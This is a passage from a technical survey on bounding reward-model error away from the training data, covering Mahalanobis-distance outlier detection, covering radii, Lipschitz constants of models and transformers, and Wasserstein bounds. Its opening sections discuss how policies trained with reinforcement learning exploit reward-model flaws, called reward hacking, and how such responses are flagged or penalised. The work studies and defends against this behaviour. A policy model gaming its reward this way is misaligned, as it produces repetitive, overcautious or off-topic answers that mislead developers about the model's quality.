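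They then measure how far a response's vector s is from typical responses, namely those of the language model before reinforcement learning. If these have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance D measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. If the feature vectors of typical responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold that only 1 percent of typical responses exceed. In 128 dimensions, a typical response has a D of about 11.3 and the threshold is about 13.0. Miao and colleagues flag every response above the threshold and track the flagged share during training.

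They tested this method on four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward model) if they were very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. These responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the trained models' other responses. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In a comparison on one model and dataset, straight-line distance and cosine distance did not separate these responses from the others. The method also did not work with a standard reward model, where outliers were not reliably cases of hacking.

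With a standard reward model, stopping training when the flagged share rose gave better results than the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy. Subtracting a multiple of D from the reward also helped. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a Llama2-7B model trained with this penalty won 39.2 percent of comparisons against the same model trained without it, lost 16.3 percent and tied the rest, with GPT-4 as the judge.

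InfoRM supplies a warning signal, and it bounds the reward model's error only under further assumptions. Miao and colleagues show that their penalty has the same form as a worst-case calculation if the true reward is a linear function of the features. The model's error function is then linear too. If its weights are small enough in a suitable sense, the error changes by at most some constant √B per unit of Mahalanobis distance, so √B plays the role of L_e. But they show only that some B exists. They chose their recommended multiplier, 0.1, by trying several values, and nothing shows that the true reward is linear in 128 numbers.

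A response can also have a small D and still be far from every training example, because D measures the distance to the centre of the typical responses, not to the nearest example. A fluent answer with one wrong digit meets none of GPT-4's three criteria, and the experiments don't show whether such answers have a large D. InfoRM also deliberately discards information, whereas a bi-Lipschitz map must retain it. If the discarded information affects the true reward, L_r is infinite in the compressed space.

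Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, detect unusual responses without choosing a measure of distance to the training data. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses and treat a large prediction error as a sign of novelty. They sampled up to 512 answers to each maths problem in the GSM8K benchmark and kept the one with the highest score. With the reward model's score alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples. When they subtracted a penalty for novelty from that score, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.1 percent.

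On BigBench-Hard, a set of tasks unlike those used to train the small network, accuracy at 512 samples was 1.7 percent with the reward model alone, 22.1 percent with the penalty alone and 11.0 percent with both. Ignoring the reward model's score worked best in that case. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats the standard one only in a simplified setting with linear rewards, so the penalty is also only a warning signal.

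### Distance to the support and to the sample

So far, δ has meant the distance to the training support, but a developer has only a finite sample from it. A test input can lie inside the support, where δ is zero, and still be far from every labelled example.

In the earlier example, r(x) = x², m(x) = x − 1/8 and the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the sample has only two points, x ≈ 0.146 and x ≈ 0.854. The line fits both exactly, so the largest error on the sample is zero, although the largest error on the support is 0.125. At the test input 1.5, the nearest sampled point is 0.646 away. With L_e = 2, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.646 = 1.29, compared with 1.125 when we start from the support. Using the sample lowers the training error but increases the distance. However, we can measure the error at labelled points, which we can't do across the whole support.

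The covering radius, which Knuth and colleagues call the dispersion, is the largest distance from any point of the support to its nearest sampled point. It connects the two versions because the uniform training error ε is at most the largest error on the sample plus L_e times the covering radius. In the example, the covering radius is 0.354, half the gap between the two points, and L_e on the support is 1, so ε is at most 0.354.

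### How many examples it takes

In one dimension, a few more points would fix this. With more features, the number of points needed grows very fast.

Suppose the features fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and let the distance between two vectors be the largest difference in any single feature (the maximum norm). The points within δ of a given example then form a smaller cube with sides of length 2δ and volume (2δ)^d. If n examples are to leave no point farther than δ from its nearest example, their small cubes must cover the whole cube, so their volumes must add up to at least 1:

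n(2δ)^d ≥ 1, and therefore δ ≥ ½ · n^(−1/d).

This holds wherever we place the examples. For a dataset with twelve features and 61,619 examples, the number of bookings in Shen and Jaillet's dataset, it gives 0.20. If the reward rises through its whole range as one feature goes from 0 to 1, L_r is at least R_max, so L_r δ alone is at least a fifth of the range at the worst point. A reward model that rises equally steeply adds at least another fifth.

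At least 96.7 percent of the space is more than 0.15 away from every example, because the cubes of points within 0.15 of an example have a total volume of at most 61,619 × 0.3¹², or about 0.033. The worst point is therefore not an isolated exception.

Halving the radius to 0.1 requires (1/0.2)¹² = 5¹² examples, about 244 million. That many is enough if they form a perfect grid with five values per feature, but real data don't form a grid. If we scattered 244 million points at random, about 37 percent of the grid's cells would be empty, and the centre of an empty cell is more than 0.1 from every point.

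| Features | Examples | Smallest possible covering radius |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61,619 | 0.013 |
| 12 | 61,619 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 80,000 | 0.46 |
| 3,000 | 80,000 | 0.498 |

A single example at the centre of the cube has a covering radius of 0.5. With thousands of features, as in the last layer of a language model, the covering radius of 80,000 examples is hardly smaller.

### Intrinsic dimension

The calculation assumes that the data fill the cube, and real data rarely do. Some hotel features, such as the loyalty tier, can take only a few values, and others are correlated. If the feature vectors lie on a k-dimensional surface inside the larger space, k, the intrinsic dimension, replaces d in the exponent. For a flat three-dimensional slice with sides of length 1, 125 examples are enough for a radius of 0.1, even if each vector has thousands of entries. If the surface is curved, the number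 of examples needed changes, but the exponent is still k.

Reward models give only indirect evidence of how many dimensions the data occupy. InfoRM predicts preferences from 128 or 256 numbers about as well as a standard reward model does on familiar data. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM was right on 73.7 percent of pairs about helpfulness and the standard model on 73.6 percent. On the unfamiliar pairs of RewardBench, InfoRM was better, at 68.7 against 64.9 percent. So this task needs far fewer features than the thousands a language model has. But Miao and colleagues chose the size of the vector in advance and did not measure how many dimensions the data occupy. The true figure could be much lower than 128. It would have to be for a feasible number of examples to cover the data, because covering 128 dimensions to a radius of 0.1 takes 5¹²⁸ examples, a number with 90 digits.

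Low-dimensional features can also result from collapse. The network that squeezed a plane onto a line had one-dimensional features, which a handful of examples can cover, but its distances were useless for recognising unfamiliar points. Low dimension helps only if the features keep every dimension along which the true reward varies.

It also helps only while test inputs stay on the surface. Training a policy to raise its score does not require its responses to stay there, and the hacked responses that stood out in InfoRM's features had moved away from the typical ones. For such responses, a small covering radius within the training support helps little, because most of the distance lies outside that support.

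## Finding the Lipschitz constants of the model and of the true reward

The error bound grows by L_m + L_r for each unit of distance between a test input and the training support. We know the model's weights, so for simple models we can compute its Lipschitz constant, L_m, with a short formula. Similar formulas exist for large neural networks, but they can give extremely high values. There is no formula for L_r, the Lipschitz constant of the true reward, so we have to estimate or assume it.

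### Multinomial logit models

The hotel model of Shen and Jaillet is a multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose among options. Each option j (a room type, or not booking at all) has a utility V_j = θ_j · φ, where φ is the feature vector and θ_j is a vector of weights. A function called the softmax turns the utilities into probabilities:

P_j = exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k).

If option j brings a reward of r_j, the model predicts the expected reward, m(φ) = Σ_j P_j r_j.

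Suppose no weight vector is longer than B and no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value. When φ moves a small step, each utility changes by some amount v_j, which is at most B times the length of the step. The softmax then changes P_j by P_j(v_j − v̄), where v̄ is the average of the v_j, weighted by the probabilities. An option gains probability only if its utility rises by more than the average. Ignoring signs, the probabilities change by Σ_j P_j|v_j − v̄| in total, which is the average distance of the v_j from their mean. For numbers between −a and a, this average distance is never more than a, so the total change is at most B times the length of the step. Each unit of probability carries a reward of at most R_max, and a long move is just a chain of small ones. Therefore

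L_m ≤ B · R_max.

Shen and Jaillet state the same result, but one lemma in their proof is wrong. The lemma bounds the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities by half the largest change in any utility, but the correct constant is 1, not one half. For example, two options with utilities of 0 each have a probability of one half. Changing the utilities to t and −t changes the two probabilities by tanh(t) in total, which is almost exactly t when t is small. For t = 0.1, the total is 0.0997, while the lemma's bound is 0.05.

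Shen and Jaillet's mistake is in how they measure the softmax's matrix of derivatives. They use its largest column sum, which is the right measure if we add up the absolute changes in both the utilities and the probabilities. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the constant is exactly ½ whenever both are measured in the same norm. But Shen and Jaillet use the largest change for the utilities and the sum of the changes for the probabilities. Their final result still holds because they replace the ½ with 1 in the next step.

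Shifting the rewards or the weights can also tighten the bound. The probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the same number from every r_j lowers m by that number everywhere and doesn't affect L_m. If the rewards lie between 0 and R_max, subtracting R_max/2 leaves none larger than R_max/2 in absolute value, so L_m ≤ B · R_max/2. Similarly, adding the same vector to every θ_j doesn't change the probabilities, so B can be the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the weight vectors.

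Suppose a customer either books a $200 room, with utility θ · φ, or books nothing, with utility 0. The original formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 200 times the length of θ. Centring the rewards reduces the factor to 100, and replacing the weight vectors θ and 0 with θ/2 and −θ/2 reduces it to 50. This is the smallest possible factor, because the booking probability is the logistic function of θ · φ, whose steepest slope is ¼, and 200 × ¼ = 50.

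All of this treats the r_j as fixed. If the reward for a booking is the room price and the price is also one of the features, raising the price changes r_j directly. That adds at most 1 to L_m if the price feature is in the same units as the rewards.

### Neural networks, layer by layer

A reward model built from a language model usually ends in a linear layer, m = w · φ + b, where φ is the vector of activations from the layer before it. If we measure straight-line distance between activations, the model's Lipschitz constant L_m is the length of w, and m changes at this rate when φ moves in the direction of w.

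This number does not account for the layers underneath, where feature collapse can occur. To state a bound in terms of distances between the network's inputs, such as word embeddings, we need a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and then applies an activation function to each entry. The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases the distance between two vectors, so the Lipschitz constant of a layer that uses it is at most the spectral norm of W. These bounds multiply when layers are applied in sequence, so the product of all the spectral norms is an upper bound on L_m.

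The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because different layers may stretch different directions the most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. But together they return positive inputs unchanged, and their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in sequence still have a true constant of 1, but the product of their norms is 10²⁰.

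*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses a cruder bound for a chain of layers. If no weight is larger than B in absolute value and no layer is wider than N, each layer's Lipschitz constant is at most BN. For eleven layers of width 1,000 with weights of up to 1, multiplying the layer bounds gives a bound of 10³³ for the whole chain.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) points out, so no known algorithm is fast for every network. A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off. Each pattern of active units has its own slope, and the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among the patterns that actually occur. A network with only 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰.

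### Self-attention

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, pose a further problem because their self-attention layers use dot products that get steeper as the inputs grow. Each of these layers replaces every token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens in the text, with weights given by a softmax of dot products between the tokens' vectors. Both vectors in a dot product come from the input, so the dot product behaves like the curve x².

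Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, as an example with two tokens shows. Let each token be a single number, x and y, and let all of the layer's learned weights be 1. For the first token, the layer gives x a score of x² and y a score of xy, turns these scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of x and y. At x = 0, both weights are one half, and the slope of the output with respect to x is ½ + y²/4. This is 25.5 if y is 10 and 2,500.5 if y is 100, and it grows without limit as y increases.

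An attention head has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restricts the input vectors to a ball of radius r for this reason and cites upper and lower bounds on the constant of a single head. The restriction is harmless at the first layer of a language model because a finite vocabulary supplies only finitely many input vectors. But the vectors can grow from layer to layer, which can increase the constants.

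Another option is to change the architecture. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* describes a transformer whose output for a given token has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to that token's vector when the context is fixed, and a finite constant with respect to the context. The paper proves that, on bounded inputs, these networks can approximate any function that has a constant of 1 in the same sense, but training may not find the weights that do so.

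### Transformers trained with a limit

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the Lipschitz constants of transformers below a known limit throughout training. After every training step, they shrank the weight matrices to keep their norms under a cap. They removed layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its spread, so small changes in the vector can greatly change the output when the spread is close to zero. They also divided the dot products in attention by the vectors' length d instead of the usual √d.

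Residual connections also had to change. An ordinary one adds a block's output to its input, so even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and twelve in a row can reach 4,096. In a network with N layers, Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average that gives the block's output a weight of 1/N and its input a weight of 1 − 1/N. If the block has a constant of at most 1, so does the average.

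The largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text.

| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary transformer) | 39.4% | 148,480 |

To match the ordinary transformer, the researchers had to raise the cap on the matrices until the Lipschitz bound reached 10²⁶⁴, and they also trained on four times as much text. If 10²⁶⁴ were the L_m of a reward model with scores between 0 and 1, the error bound would be vacuous unless δ were below 10⁻²⁶⁴, which in practice means testing only on the training inputs.

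However, the network is almost certainly far less sensitive than that. Its largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160, about a thousandth of the ordinary transformer's, and Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that their bound is loose. They calculate the bound by finding how large the activations could get if every layer amplified them as much as its weights allow, and then how steep attention could be at that size. Activations on real text are far smaller than this worst case.

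Small networks did much better. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with a lower loss than a larger published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though the baseline may not have been well tuned. Two small image classifiers both had an accuracy of about 45 percent, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept its accuracy under larger image alterations designed to cause mistakes. So a low bound can accompany robustness, but nobody has yet combined a low bound with full performance in a language model of even moderate size.

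### Tighter and local estimates

Recent work has tightened some of these bounds. Many papers used 1 as the softmax's Lipschitz constant, and replacing it with Nair's ½ halves a published bound for one variant of attention. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* corrects the constants of several common activation functions and gives a bound for networks whose layers branch and merge in any pattern without loops. Removing a factor of 2 from each of 32 layers would reduce a bound by a factor of about four billion, which is small compared with 10²⁶⁴.

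*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) estimates how much a network's output can change near a given input by sampling points around it. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, this scaled better than two established methods, LipMIP and LipSDP. According to the paper, the method is still far from the scale of foundation models. Unlike LipMIP and LipSDP, sampling can also miss the steepest spot, so the estimate may be too low.

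Even an exact Lipschitz constant can be misleading. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make it arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly flat everywhere else. A local constant describes typical behaviour better. At any one input, it is the length of the gradient, which standard neural network software computes in one pass. But it holds only very close to that input, and δ may be a much larger distance.

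Developers can also lower the local Lipschitz constant during training. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, learned a reward function from expert demonstrations and penalised steep gradients at sampled inputs. Leaving the reward unconstrained gave the worst results of the methods they compared. They stress that the penalty makes the reward Lipschitz only locally, where they apply it, and they study which inputs to choose. For an error bound, the penalty would have to keep gradients small all the way from the training data to the test inputs, and it still wouldn't prove that gradients are small between the sampled points.

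A guarantee always requires L_r, but it requires L_m only if it is made before the test inputs are known, so these extremely large numbers for L_m can often be avoided.

### Smooth in the inputs or in the parameters

Some papers prove that a model is smooth in its parameters, which is a different property from being smooth in its inputs. For example, the function m(x) = 1000x + θ changes by 1 per unit of its parameter θ and by 1,000 per unit of its input x. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* derives separate constants for the two cases. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, one of Zhang, Wei and Zhang's (2026) results requires models that are Lipschitz in both inputs and parameters, and rewards that are Lipschitz in their inputs. They assume the condition on the rewards without measuring it.

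In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) train policies towards flat optima, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly affect the policy's score. They prove that at these optima the reward model's score rarely changes sharply between similar actions of the policy. The proof also assumes that actions are continuous with normally distributed noise and that the reward model's slope changes gradually.

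Ackermann and colleagues also assume that the true reward is Lipschitz, with constant L_r, so a steep enough change in the reward model's scores is evidence of error. If two actions are a distance d apart and the model's scores for them differ by K > L_r d, at least one score must be wrong by at least (K − L_r d)/2. They acknowledge that a suitable distance is hard to define for language models, and they don't show that their method avoids regions where the reward model is flat but wrong.

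### Slopes between labelled examples

The obvious way to estimate L_r is to divide the difference in reward between two labelled inputs by the distance between them, and take the largest such slope over all pairs. If the labels are exact, no slope can exceed L_r, so the estimate is a lower bound. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) uses this kind of estimate, the smallest constant consistent with the data, and proves that it approaches the true constant as it is updated with new data.

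No finite number of labels can give an upper limit on the true reward's Lipschitz constant. Suppose we have labels at intervals of 0.01 along a line, all equal to zero. Between two of them, the true reward could rise at a slope of 1,000 to a height of 5 and return to zero by the next label. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that unless we have sampled every input, the data can give a lower confidence bound on the constant but not an upper one. Because the spike lies between training points, this problem is separate from the false bound we get by measuring a constant on the training region and using it outside.

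More features make the underestimate worse. The slope between two distant points is an average over the path between them, which smooths out steep stretches, and in high dimensions nearly all pairs are distant. In a cube with 100 features and sides of length 1, two random points are typically about 4.1 apart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope between a typical pair is at most about 0.25, even if L_r is 1,000. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) proves that estimating the constant gets harder with every added dimension, for every function.

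*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyzes the worst case, in which the function reaches its steepest slope at only one point. A good estimate then needs a pair of samples that fall close to this point and line up with the steepest direction. With d features, the number of random samples the paper's guarantee requires grows like 1/t^(2d−1), where t is how far the estimate may fall below the true Lipschitz constant. For twelve features, halving t multiplies the number of samples by 2²³, or about eight million.

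Noise in the ratings inflates the estimated Lipschitz constant. If two raters give the same reply scores of 0.6 and 0.7, the distance is zero and the slope is infinite. If they give those scores to two paraphrases that are 0.001 apart, the slope is 100. Collecting more data makes this worse, because close pairs become more common while the disagreement stays the same.

When the noise has a known maximum, we can correct for it by subtracting twice that maximum from the difference between the labels before dividing, since each label may be off by that much. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses a more general form of this correction. If each rating can be off by 0.05, the difference of 0.1 between the two raters could be entirely noise, so we can't learn anything about the slope from it. The corrected estimate is still a lower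 limit. According to the paper, with enough random samples, the estimated constant will very probably hold for nearly all new samples from the same distribution. 300 samples are enough for a 95 percent chance that at most 1 percent of new samples violate it.

The slope at the remaining 1 percent of inputs can be arbitrarily steep, and training a policy to maximise m may steer it towards exactly those inputs. Human ratings don't have a known maximum error either, except the width of the rating scale. Keslin allows for normally distributed noise by averaging repeated measurements at each input. The method looks for the smallest constant at which some function still fits the averages reasonably well, which also gives a lower bound.

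### Extrapolating from the steepest slopes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It can estimate how high a river might rise from the highest level in each past year, including levels that nobody has yet seen. Knuth and colleagues applied it to slopes in 2020. The constant they needed was L_e, for the error of their robot model. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw many random pairs of points from the region of interest, compute the slope of the error for each pair, and keep only the steepest.
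2. Repeat this with new pairs to get a collection of such maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. It has a ceiling, γ, and gives the probability that a maximum is below w as exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for every w under the ceiling.
4. Check the fit with a standard statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov), and give up if it fails.
5. Use the estimated ceiling plus a safety margin as L_e.

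As the number of pairs per batch grows, the distribution of the maxima can converge to only three families, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper bound. Knuth and colleagues set the margin so that the estimate exceeds the true constant with 97.5 percent probability. They note that this probability is correct only in the limit of infinitely large batches. With finite batches, every pair can miss a narrow spike, and the fit can then look perfect because the spike doesn't affect the maxima.

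The pairs have to be independent samples from the region the guarantee covers, and the true function must be known at each of them. Knuth and colleagues therefore held out some samples from training. Developers of reward models often lack true rewards for a random sample of the new inputs.

They first tried the method on a simulated system that moves in a plane. They trained a model on 9,000 points and used another 1,000 to estimate L_e at 0.117, plus a margin of 0.0007. From this estimate, the largest training error and the distance between the data points, they calculated a guaranteed limit of 0.215 on the model's error per step. Their planner stays inside the region where the guarantee holds, and a controller corrects the course at every step, which should keep the system within 0.215 of the plan.

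In 70 tasks with random starts and goals, the new planner deviated by 0.099 on average and by 0.199 at most. A standard planner that ignored the region deviated by 8.7 on average, even though the researchers counted the better of its two attempts, one of which used a model trained on all 10,000 points. Without the corrections made at every step, the new planner deviated by 12.8 on average, more than the standard planner's 10.4.

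The second test used a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and six controls. Nine million points were used for training and another million for the estimate. The guarantee was 0.134. The largest deviation was 0.008 or 0.011 (the paper gives both figures), compared with an average of 10.6 for the standard planner. The quadrotor never collided in 500 further plans around obstacles.

The third was a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The guarantee was 0.111, and the largest deviation was 0.038. The standard planner's average was only 0.090, but its worst case was 1.265. In a separate test with obstacles, the largest deviation was 0.107, just under the guaranteed 0.111.

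These results are encouraging, but they come from noiseless simulations in which the error changed slowly. Every estimated constant was below 0.22, and the method reports failure if the estimate reaches 1. The guarantee for a plan also depends on three estimated constants, so it holds with probability 0.975³, or about 93 percent.

### Later methods

Two years later, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, pointed out that the first method is unusable on real robots because noise makes the slopes unbounded. They instead trained a second network to predict how large the model's error might be at each input. They used extreme value theory to estimate the most by which the actual error, including noise, exceeds this prediction anywhere in the region, and added that amount as a buffer. This method assumes that the noise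 is bounded, but doesn't need the Lipschitz constant of the model's error. It worked on a real quadrotor and a real wheeled robot, while baselines that ignored model error and noise were unsafe.

Anyone who can get true rewards for random inputs from the test region can estimate the largest error there directly, without L_r or δ. A Lipschitz bound is most useful where such labels are missing, but the slope method doesn't work there either, because it needs the same labels.

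Other researchers in control theory still estimate constants from slopes. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) calculates three of the four constants it needs and estimates the fourth from data, noting that the estimate converges only in the limit. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the reverse Weibull fit as one option but calls the constant "critical prior knowledge".

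*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for the unknown function at every input. If the function is smooth enough, its derivative is also a Gaussian process, so the model gives a range for the slope at every input, including those between the data points. The steepest slope in these ranges bounds the Lipschitz constant of the model's error with high probability. This bound depends on an assumption about the kernel, the formula that specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A kernel that makes narrow spikes very unlikely gives a low constant, but there may not be enough data to confirm that the kernel is right.

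According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), random samples alone can show that violations are probably rare, while samples combined with a Lipschitz constant can rule them out, provided someone can supply that constant.

### Working backwards from a useful bound

The true reward's Lipschitz constant, L_r, usually comes from an assumption. Shen and Jaillet argue that customers' valuations change smoothly with prices, a standard assumption in economics. This assumption makes a finite L_r plausible but doesn't give its value.

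We can still calculate how large L_r can be before the bound stops being useful. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.2 and L_m is 1. The bound is then 0.1 + (1 + L_r) × 0.2, which is below 1 only if L_r is below 3.5. Someone who knows the field may be able to judge whether the true reward could change that fast without knowing its exact constant.

Observed slopes can also show that the bound is vacuous, but not that it is informative. For example, if two exact labels differ by 0.4 at a distance of 0.1, then L_r is at least 4, which is large enough to make the bound vacuous.

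## Bounds from average error: Wasserstein distance and density ratios

The pointwise bounds start from the uniform training error, ε, but a developer can't determine ε from a finite sample. Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 10,000 fresh inputs from the training distribution, with exact rewards between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, the sample's average absolute error has at least a 95 percent chance of being within 0.014 of the average over the whole distribution. But if the model is off by 0.9 on one input in 100,000, there is a 90 percent chance that the sample contains no such input.

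A Lipschitz condition on the error function helps a little in bounding the largest error from the average, because a large error at one input forces errors nearby, and these raise the average. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, L_e is 1 and the average absolute error is 0.01. With one feature, the largest error is then at most 0.14. With twelve features, and distance measured in the maximum norm, it can be as high as 0.85, because an error that peaks in a corner of the cube is large in only a small part of the volume and adds little to the average. It is usually better to use the average training error to bound the average error on the test distribution.

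### The Wasserstein bound

A transport plan is a way of drawing pairs (x, y) in which x follows the training distribution and y follows the test distribution. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, is the smallest average distance between x and y that any plan achieves. For every pair,

|e(y)| ≤ |e(x)| + L_e · (distance between x and y).

Now average both sides over all pairs. The left side becomes the average test error, and the right side becomes the average training error plus L_e times the plan's average distance. This holds for every plan, including the cheapest one, so

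average test error ≤ average training error + L_e · W₁.

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem leads to the same bound and also shows that the distance term can't be any smaller in general. According to the theorem, W₁ is the largest possible value of

(average of f over the test distribution) − (average of f over the training distribution),

where f can be any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Taking absolute values never makes a function steeper, so |e|/L_e is one of these functions, and the bound follows. If the error happens to be L_e times the function that gives the largest value, plus a constant to keep it positive, the two sides of the bound are equal.

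W₁ can be much smaller than the feature shift δ. If 1 percent of inputs move by 0.5 and the rest stay where they are, δ can be 0.5, but W₁ is at most 0.005. W₁ can also be larger than δ, because a transport plan has to use every training input, not just the nearest ones. If the test inputs all lie in one half of the training region, W₁ is positive even though δ is zero.

### True rewards with jumps

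This bound comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to train on labelled data from one distribution and predict on unlabelled data from another. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016) proves a version for functions from a space defined by a kernel. The proof assumes that the loss has a norm of at most 1 in that space, which makes it Lipschitz with a constant of 1 in the distance defined by the kernel.

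Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018) show in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* that if two predictors both have Lipschitz constants of at most K, their average disagreement on test inputs exceeds their average disagreement on training inputs by at most 2K · W₁. When the reward model and the true reward r both meet this condition, this is the bound above with L_m + L_r = 2K in place of L_e.

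Their main theorem doesn't require r to be Lipschitz. Among all functions with a constant of at most K, let h be the one with the smallest sum of training error and test error, and call that sum λ. The reward model m must also have a constant of at most K. Then:

- The test error of m is at most the test disagreement between m and h, plus the test error of h.
- The test disagreement is at most the training disagreement plus 2K · W₁.
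- The training disagreement is at most the training error of m plus the training error of h.

Together, these give

average test error ≤ average training error + 2K · W₁ + λ.

The joint-error term λ keeps the bound finite even for a pass/fail reward, which has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose r jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the test inputs are uniform on [0.01, 1.01]. W₁ is then 0.01. A ramp of slope K centred on the jump has an average error of 1/(4K) under each distribution, so λ is at most 1/(2K). With K = 5, the distance term and λ are each at most 0.1, so the test error is at most the training error plus 0.2. A steeper ramp would fit the jump better but increase the distance term.

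Computing λ requires true rewards at the test inputs, so assuming that λ is small, like assuming a value for L_r, means assuming something about r outside the training data. Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, interpret λ as a measure of whether adaptation can succeed.

*Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (Courty, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) gives a bound that lets a function violate the Lipschitz condition on some of the paired inputs, and adds a term proportional to the share of such pairs. In the pass/fail example, the optimal transport plan moves every input by 0.01, and only 1 percent of the pairs lie on opposite sides of the jump, so r differs by 0.01 on average within a pair. A reward model with a slope of at most 5 differs by at most 0.05 within a pair. The test error is therefore at most 0.06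 above the training error, instead of 0.2.

Another way to remove λ is to include the reward in the distance. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares distributions of inputs and labels together. If m has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, its absolute error changes by at most K per unit of input distance and 1 per unit of reward, so by at most √(K² + 1) per unit of combined distance. The resulting bound also holds if the reward function changes. But measuring the combined distance requires true rewards for a sample of test inputs, and those rewards could be used to estimate the test error directly, without the bound.

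### Squared error and high dimensions

Using squared error, as regression does, complicates the bound. Wang and Mao state that for any loss that changes by at most β per unit of distance, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most β · W₁. Since e(x)² − e(y)² = (e(x) + e(y))(e(x) − e(y)), squared error needs β = 2M · L_e, where M is the largest absolute error. If rewards and predictions both lie between 0 and R_max, we can replace M with R_max, but this makes the bound depend on a worst case again. Taking the square root of the average squared error is simpler. The average absolute error is never larger than this root-mean-square error, so we can use the root-mean-square error as the training error in the original bound.

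Estimating W₁ from samples is harder. If the inputs fill a twelve-dimensional cube evenly and we have 61,619 examples, the size of the hotel dataset, the volume argument used for the covering radius shows that the average distance from a point in the cube to its nearest example is at least 0.18. The sample is therefore at least 0.18 away, in W₁, from the distribution that produced it. Two samples of this size would typically appear at least that far apart even if they came from the same distribution. Overestimating W₁ is safe, and the error is in that direction on average, but with L_e = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, it alone adds 0.18 to the bound.

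Redko and colleagues use a theorem under which a sample is probably within Wasserstein distance t of its distribution if the sample size exceeds a constant times 1/t^(d′+2), where d′ is any number greater than the number of features. With twelve features, halving t multiplies the required sample size by more than 16,000.

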